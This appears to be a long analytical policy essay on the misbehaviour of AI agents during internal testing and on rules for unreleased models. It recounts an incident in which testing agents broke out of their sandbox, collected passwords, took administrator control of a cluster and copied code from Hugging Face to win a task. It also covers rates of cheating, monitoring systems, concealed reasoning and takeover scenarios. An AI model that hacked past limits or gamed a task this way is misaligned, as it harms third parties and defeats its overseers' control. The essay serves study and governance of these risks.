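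Misalignment is therefore a better name for the cause. The agents met Google DeepMind's condition of knowingly causing harm, since several had written down the reason to stop. The best argument against the label is that the test pushed the models towards this behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to hack, removed the safeguards and set tasks that may have had no solution. In a later experiment, the company found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them.

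A model whose behavior varies that much with its surroundings probably doesn't have a fixed goal of breaking into other people's computers. It can still be misaligned in a narrower way, by valuing a good score more than the limits on how to get it. This is reward hacking. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the same fault in a cleaning robot, but these agents are far more capable.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published by the legal site Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) blamed OpenAI and argued that the company had described its own failure of control as proof of how powerful its models were. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Klonick wrote. OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its hacking models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick did not think OpenAI had staged the attack, but worried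 that lawmakers who accepted the company's story would regulate runaway machines instead of firms that cut corners. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, similarly called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

Klonick wrote on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's full report, which supports much of the criticism. OpenAI had seen warnings since May, let a test continue after the June alert, and left its best monitor switched off. Klonick went too far in concluding that the models got out because someone had left the door open, since they used flaws unknown to the software's maker. Hugging Face had also described a sophisticated attack by autonomous agents before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so that part of the story was not OpenAI's marketing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what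 the attack implied. The two criticisms are compatible, because a company that tests models that are skilled at hacking should both expect them to find an unknown flaw eventually and monitor the tests closely enough to notice.

Whether this was a failure of internal deployment depends on how broadly one uses the term. The model was available only inside OpenAI and had no customers when it harmed another company. But it was being tested at the time. Apollo had worried mainly about models that do a company's research with generous access to its systems, whereas OpenAI had meant to give these agents very little access. Even SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that covered internal use, exempted "reasonable evaluation". The UK case shows that the same thing can happen at an outside tester's premises. "Failure of internal testing" describes the July incident more exactly. That description is awkward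 for policies that rely on tests before release, because the test itself exposed Hugging Face to the model.

It is harder to call the incident a step towards AI takeover, though there are some resemblances. The agents divided up work, collected passwords and access that might be useful later, and gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most already had the right answer but kept going in case it did not count, much as Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker endlessly recounts its paperclips. This is evidence for his claim that a modest goal can lead a system to seek resources and control.

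But the agents sought those resources to pass a test, and METR and Redwood's findings on their motives give no sign of a plan to rule anyone. The agents interfered with one another and wrote their intentions in notes that people could read. The incident was also not quite a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started every run itself. OpenAI's security team began investigating on July 19 and within a day had linked the agents to Hugging Face, which fits METR's conclusion in May that agents could not hide from an active investigation. The incident makes takeover more credible mainly because it shows that agents are gaining the skills takeover would require, including hacking and working together without permission, before developers have learned to supervise them.

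### How common such behaviour is

The available rates of misbehavior vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very hard task, and Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of the UK institute's runs. But when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, it found the four break-ins it already knew about and nothing else as serious.

The high figures come from difficult tasks or from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, while the 481 million transcripts included a lot of activity unrelated to hacking or the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Its later disclosure, in October, also shows that the total depends on how serious an action must be to be counted. The evidence makes it likely that current agents will sometimes break rules when a task is very hard and the limits are weak. It doesn't show how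 often this happens in everyday work inside an AI company, and it is even less informative about companies that have not let anyone look.

It also does not give a probability of catastrophe. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's July models was low. The second time, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If so, the conditions for the more serious dangers may be developing faster than Anthropic had judged.

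Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day. Anthropic had first removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it noted that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The largest gap concerns deliberate concealment. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because the agents had described their actions in their chains of thought and in messages to one another. A model that kept its plans out of both would be much harder to find by the same methods, so the fact that no such case has been found is only weak evidence that none exists.

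## Rules for AI that has not been released

In 2025, AI companies, through their safety policies, and California lawmakers began to write more rules for models that only a company's own staff can use. Most of these rules require a company to study the danger and report what it finds, but very few would require it to stop developing or using the model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of OpenAI's second framework, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the first, from December 2023, had only one sentence on misalignment. To guard against "critical" risks, the company wanted reliable evidence that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". It did not say what evidence would be enough.

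The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is much clearer about where the danger could arise. It covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI. Once a model reaches High in hacking, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment".

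Hacking matters here because a model that is good at it might break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment where a company runs untrusted code) or get past the software that monitors it. OpenAI wrote that if such a model could also work for a long time without direction, it could compromise the company's ability to track all the other risks, and fifteen months later OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

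The framework is less demanding about AI research. A model rates High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, but that rating triggers only security controls. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that it also triggered safeguards against misalignment. Their omission is a gap, because Apollo's main worry was a misaligned system doing its developer's research. At the Critical level, where AI might produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

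OpenAI lists five arguments that a model will not cause severe harm through misalignment. The model might have good values, follow instructions reliably, lack the ability to work alone, lack the access it would need, or be under effective oversight. One of these can be enough for a given danger. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI seemed willing to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence of good values, though a scheming model could fake that behaviour. He also thought that a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk sets almost no standard for how safe a model has to be.

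Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework put off dealing with misaligned systems. In February 2025 the company added "deceptive alignment", with warning levels for models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had promised to review safety cases only before external launches, but in September 2025 it extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its warning levels for AI research. This new trigger for reviews fills the gap that Stein-Perlman saw in OpenAI's trigger.

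### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy had covered use by its own staff since 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, added a threshold for misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings". Under version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July, an AI system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

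A system can meet the threshold without any sign that it is inclined to do this. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI that major AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. Apollo made this argument in 2025.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to fairly little. The company promises to publish a Risk Report describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. But it only recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its AI will not carry out such sabotage. At first that argument can depend mostly on the limits of the AI's abilities. These limits were also METR's main reason in October for agreeing that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Later the argument would also need support from code review,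 monitoring, restrictions on internal access and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all of its public models, plus any internal model that it believes could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. The reports always cover internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

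A dangerous model might appear just after a report, so the policy also has a 30-day rule. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so staff could be using a model for weeks before the 30 days begin.

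Automated research has been harder to define. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own work. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

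In July 2026 Anthropic explained that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This reasoning makes sense for a threshold meant to detect an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, because an AI system that does most of a company's research has the same access to its successors whether or not progress is speeding up.

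Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed this threshold and the company has also removed so much from the public report that readers could not judge its conclusions. In practice it has invited reviewers, including METR, earlier than this. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review.

Until July, Anthropic gave the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. Fewer people may therefore see the full report, which should make leaks less likely but would also leave fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

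### The promise to pause

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or deploy a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In its most disputed change, version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They now include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights.

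Anthropic's explanation is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, describe a second reason. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

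Some people complained that Anthropic had let its promise seem more binding than it was. The first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought even a conditional promise had been useful, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They worried that other companies would retreat from their own promises without issuing similar reports.

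Their overall view of the policy became more favourable as they studied it. They preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explained in a structured way why it had gone ahead with an internal model. But they thought Anthropic was largely assessing its own work.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have adequate safeguards, and its own are worse. To recognize either situation, Anthropic would need to know a good deal about its competitors' internal models, which those competitors have strong reasons to hide.

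The company's reasoning is strongest against a pause of years, which is roughly what theft-proof security might take, and weaker against short pauses. A two-week delay sets a leading developer back somewhat, but it is unlikely to let a reckless competitor take the lead, and OpenAI managed a delay of that length in August.

### State and European law

If the problem is that no company will act alone, as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that stronger regulation is needed. Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose information.

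California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, which would have banned some internal uses of dangerous models. SB 53's full requirements apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state keeps the summaries confidential.

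New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Negotiations before the signing brought it much closer to California's law, but it gives companies less time to report an incident.

In Europe, companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This goes further than the American laws, though each company is the first to judge whether its own model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties in the Act since August 2026.

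| Rule | Who tells whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers tell California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose |
| SB 53 | Developers tell the same office | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery |
| RAISE Act | Large developers tell New York State | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours |
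| EU Code | Signatories tell the Commission's AI Office | How they have assessed and reduced a model's risks | Before the model goes on the EU market |
| EU Code | Signatories tell the AI Office | Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic tells the public | An analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | Within 30 days of deciding that it is riskier |

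OpenAI publicly announced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but California's SB 53 probably did not require it to report the attack to the state. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Copying private code from Hugging Face's servers did far less harm than that.

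The fourth kind is a closer fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking rather than their honesty, so the exception might not have applied. But investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI could have disputed how much the incident showed about catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in force.

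The EU Code has a lower reporting threshold for this sort of event. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. It is unclear whether this would cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, because the Act's duties apply to models on the European market.

Penalties in the United States are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

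California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but companies have written documents for regulators that are separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53. Its Preparedness Framework, which promises to halt development at the Critical level, remains voluntary. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company would probably not be breaking the law if it broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy.

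OpenAI's document for regulators covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. The document has three tiers for loss of control. In the second, a model does the work of a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

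### Proposals for closer oversight

METR's January 2025 post recommended testing models before and during training instead of relying on a test just before release. It also called for better security and internal monitoring, and for companies to be more open about what their best unreleased models can do.

Apollo's proposals were more detailed. Stix and colleagues looked at how governments regulate research on dangerous pathogens, toxic chemicals and pesticides. Those rules limit who may handle a substance long before there is a product. They proposed that each AI company write down which people and AI systems may use an internal model, and for what. A technical team would monitor how staff used the model, and a separate board would decide whether to allow that use. The company would share the most important safety information with the government, and the two would plan together for emergencies.

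An internal board could restrain an overenthusiastic research team, but it would do less against a chief executive who chose its members. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that companies whose AI can automate research will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. It does not say who would enforce those controls.

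Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has proposed that companies test their best internal model at regular intervals. With a fixed schedule, nobody would have to decide whether a model counted as "deployed" or whether its risks were "significantly" greater, and a company could not put off a test by delaying a release.

Choosing how often to test is difficult. Anthropic originally planned to test at least every three months, but changed this to six in 2024 because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. Six months is a long time when new models arrive every few months. Companies could run a quick test every month or two and a full one twice a year, with an extra test whenever they give a model much wider access to their systems.

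Regular tests would also show outsiders only what the model was like on the day of each test. They would reveal little about whether the company monitored the model properly the rest of the time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI soon had to apply its own rules to Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

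On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development for safety.

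OpenAI followed its framework only on a generous reading. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before it had a model at that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was still under way in August. Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, and a significant amount stayed paused. In its defence, OpenAI did not yet know that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this by September 1, when its *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

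The biggest change was to monitoring, which had not covered the July tests. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools.

Each time the model produces a token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, a simple detector examines the model's internal activity. If the detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful AI systems that read the model's reasoning and check what it has done. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong.

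OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Much of the company's work falls outside the system, so monitoring uses less than 20% of its total computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not charge customers for the monitoring. The company also said that tighter security had meant great cost and delays for its research.

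These costs are large enough to tempt a company that is behind, or one that thinks the danger has passed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example, saying that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. METR's October review gives some reason to doubt that claim, because METR was not confident in Anthropic's methods for detecting risk.

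No law required OpenAI to pause, and none would have stopped it from resuming the next day. Outsiders could not be sure who was responsible for applying the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company had also begun to let outsiders check some of its work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure place to work on its premises. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It lets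 the assessors see much more than a quarterly summary would show them, but it is a voluntary pilot, and a company that wanted to hide something could decline to host one.

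## Whether delaying public release reduces risk

A government or company can delay a model's release without inspecting the developer's internal operations. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government both used delays to keep criminals from getting models that were good at hacking. But a delay doesn't stop the developer's own staff from using the model, and it widens the gap between the developer's best model and the best one available to the public. If the main danger arises inside the company, a delay could increase that danger.

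*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project post from around the end of June 2026, makes this argument. It gives one person's views, not the organisation's. The newsletter directory Reletter, in its entry for *AI Futures Research Notes*, lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's writers.

### The argument against delay

The author starts with a simple loop. A company uses a model internally to build a stronger one, then releases the stronger one. If the released model has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next model. In this loop, takeover comes after a release, so release looks like the right point for a safety check.

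The author thinks this is a mistake, because the goals of the stronger model depend on the model that built it. Once a company lets a misaligned model, or one that serves only a few people, run all its AI research, that model can shape its successors. In the scenario *AI 2027*, company and government leaders already defer to the misaligned Agent-5 by December 2027, and its descendant kills off humanity in 2030, so a check in 2030 would be far too late.

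A company could try never to release a model that might take over. This would help in principle, because taking over from inside one company requires more ability than taking over after a public release. The author doubts that it would work in practice. Such an AI might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people arguing about its release. Competitors would pressure the company to sell something so useful. The AI might also escape, or a thief might steal and release it.

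Delay also has drawbacks. Officials and researchers learn later what AI can do, and fewer people have the best systems. Tools that could speed up safety research or help people coordinate also arrive later. The author thinks that sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of public release.

The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. It would have companies release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research *before* using them for their own research, reversing the usual order. The author is also wary of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, because both require work before a release. Making companies liable for harm raises a similar concern, because liability might delay releases without affecting internal use. The concern about liability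 looks weaker since July, when a test inside OpenAI harmed Hugging Face.

The loop assumes a model that can do AI research largely by itself. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 judged that the underlying model was still well below the company's human engineers at this work. The argument about inherited goals therefore applies mainly to later models. For the models of mid-2026, the case against delay depends more on what the public and outside researchers miss out on.

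One reader commented that a takeover from internal use seemed much more likely than one after release. If so, delaying release does even less to prevent a takeover, but early release also does less, since an AI that takes over from inside the company doesn't need to be released first. Early release would then help only by alerting people sooner. Another reader concluded that companies should delay development and internal use.

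### Mythos and Fable

The post complains that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting". That count starts on February 24, when, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model. Anthropic was worried enough to review the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, a step it had never taken before. It released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, to the public on June 9, 105 days after staff use began.

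Mythos Preview stayed restricted, so the post is correct on a narrow reading. But Fable 5 gave the public similar or better abilities in most areas. Hacking was the exception, because Fable 5's filters pass hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. The gap between internal and public models therefore depends on the ability measured. In June it shrank for ordinary programming, as far as outsiders could tell, but stayed wide for hacking. Anthropic did the same in September, when it released Fable 5.1 generally and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

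Fable had already been available for three days when the US government intervened, although the post also describes the government as delaying its deployment. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers.

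Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, describing a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

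The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

The order also limited internal use, because it covered foreign employees. But it restricted access by nationality rather than by use, so an American employee could still use the model for AI research, the use that most worries the post's author.

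### GPT-5.6

White House officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release, which came 13 days later, on July 9.

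Accounts differed on whether the government had held the model back. A source said the administration had given a "green light" after more tests, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official pointed to Trump's June order, which rules out mandatory licences. The official seems right about the law, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

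While officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, agents inside OpenAI were already misusing the company's systems, and the agents broke into Hugging Face two days after the wide release. The limits on customers did nothing to prevent this, which is consistent with the post's argument. Earlier release would not have prevented it either, because the main model involved was never meant for customers and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

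### Misuse, rivals and first steps

The obvious objection to early release is that it helps criminals and terrorists. The AI Futures Project post accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk for a while. It argues that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. Refusing requests about software flaws hinders defenders much more.

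The author finds the effect of delay unclear over one to five years, since frequent releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders prepare. Over longer periods, the author suspects that delay does harm. If future superintelligences invent most of the dangerous technology, how well society has handled AI generally will matter more than whether it has fixed particular flaws. This last argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

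The author also considers a permanent lag, in which the public always gets models somewhat behind the frontier and defenders always have better ones. The author says this might be the best policy against misuse. But it would be expensive, and if a company ever released everything it had held back at once, society would face a sudden jump in capabilities it had not prepared for.

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back looks reasonable by these standards, although the author thinks the company should have released the model soon after training because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. Attacks on hospitals and banks can do great damage short of that, and Anthropic's partners had specific work to do in the nine weeks between the April announcement and Fable 5's release. The model could not yet run AI research by itself, so keeping it inside the company was also less dangerous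 than in the loop the author describes. A delay of a year, or one with no plan for using the time, would be much harder to defend.

The author thinks the biggest downside of early release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' research. Other developers can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its outputs. Anthropic has tried to limit this with filters in Fable 5 that send requests about building frontier language models to an older model.

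In this objection, the post treats the leading company's shrinking lead as a drawback, but it also presents the spread of power as a benefit of public release, even though both effects come from the same event. Losing the lead is dangerous if the company would have used it for safety work, but it makes everyone else safer if the company's leaders would have used it to seize power.

General release also gives a misaligned model more places to do harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it added to its assessment the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The post's loop allows for a takeover after release, but the author says little about this slower kind of sabotage.

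A last objection is that delaying release may be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. The author finds this quite possible and asks only that people with this aim admit it, at least to themselves. The events of 2026 have given the idea little support so far. OpenAI paused some internal work in August, but it did so after a break-in and a worrying assessment of its next model, Astra, not because the government had delayed GPT-5.6.

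Bostrom (2026) reaches a different conclusion about timing by asking what would be best for people already alive, many of whom advanced AI might save from disease or old age. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although badly run pauses could do more harm than good. This plan avoids the post's objection only if the pause also stops the AGI from building its successor.

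### Slowing work inside the company

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by five writers connected with the AI Futures Project, later proposed ways to slow AI inside companies. The first was a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies could still earn money during the halt by running existing models for customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results it must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

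Lifland and colleagues also propose letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They call the result a "negative internal-public gap", since customers could have a model before the developer's own researchers were allowed to rely on it. Outside auditors would have to decide which work counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with practice, but exceptions for testing and safety research would give companies opportunities to cheat.

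Lifland and colleagues would prefer a legal limit on risk, if governments could run it well. They suggest, for example, that independent assessors might allow each company a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. For three companies over 18 months, if each month's risk is independent, the total chance would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. They acknowledge that this is enormously high, but they offer it because going at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover in their example. These figures are illustrative, and companies could easily dispute a limit that depends on such estimates.

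### Five policies compared

No policy works equally well against outside misuse, misaligned AI inside a company, and seizure of power by insiders. The scores below are rough judgements of how much each policy alone would change each danger over the next year or so, assuming the danger is real. A score of +2 means a large reduction, 0 means little or no clear effect, and −1 means a moderate increase. A question mark means the score depends heavily on a disputed assumption.

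| Policy | Outside misuse | Misaligned AI inside a company | Seizure of power by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay public release | +1 | 0? | −1? |
| Limit internal use | 0 | +2 | +1? |
| Internal transparency | 0 | +1 | +2? |
| Release early | −1 | 0? | +1? |
| Halt development | +1 | +2? | +1? |

Delaying release keeps a new model from malicious customers and gives defenders time. It scores less than +2 against misuse because thieves may steal the model and competitors may soon sell something similar. Its effect on misaligned AI is disputed. The AI Futures post's argument implies a score below zero, because outsiders lose the chance to study the model, while Anthropic's worry about sabotage elsewhere supports delay. Delay also helps insiders who want power by letting them keep a better model to themselves. This matters only if their lead is large, so a two-week delay with competitors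 close behind would change very little.

**Limiting internal use**, for example with the nine-month rule, leaves customers' access unchanged, so it scores 0 against misuse. It does the most against misaligned AI because it stops a new model from working on its successor while people are still learning how the new model behaves. It wouldn't prevent accidents during testing, like the one at OpenAI in July. It works against insiders only if the chief executive can't overrule whoever enforces it.

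**Internal transparency** means telling outsiders what a company's best models can do and how its staff use them. It has little effect on misuse if the company keeps its methods and weights secret. It lets outsiders spot warning signs that staff have missed, but nobody has to act on them, so it scores only +1 against misaligned AI. It could do more against a seizure of power, which is much easier to prepare in secret. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, attributes much of this danger to laboratory leaders "acting in secret" and proposes a committee of Congress that could demand their testimony and confidential information. Internal transparency's high score against a seizure of power depends on companies reporting honestly and the government not helping the plotters. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to disclose publicly how far they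 have automated their research, which would make the second condition less important.

**Early release** reverses the effects of delay, so its scores have the opposite signs. It gives criminals access sooner and reduces the insiders' advantage. Its effect on misaligned AI depends on whether customers would find faults that the developer's tests had missed. They might well find clumsy ones, but a model that hides its goals from testers could hide them from customers too. Requiring developers to release a model before using it for internal research would help much more, because it would also limit internal use.

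**Halting development** prevents more dangerous models from appearing, but criminals can still misuse existing ones. Its score of +2 against misaligned AI is based on the assumption that every leading developer stops and that others can verify this. If only the careful companies stop, the next model may come from a careless one. A halt keeps insiders from extending their lead, but it could also preserve their existing lead, especially if they are allowed to keep using a model that nobody else can access. It also gives whoever enforces it considerable power over the industry.

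Some of these policies make up for each other's weaknesses. A company that delays a release and also keeps its own researchers from using the model protects against misuse without the new model being used to develop its successor. OpenAI's August pause on Astra did part of this.

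## How far opinion moved, and why

Over two decades, the best-known writings about AI danger came to cover malicious users, and then models used inside companies, alongside the older fear of takeover. This doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because a small number of people write most of the widely read documents. Surveys that asked the same researchers the same question about sources of danger every few years could show whether they did, but nobody appears to have run any.

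### Surveys of safety researchers

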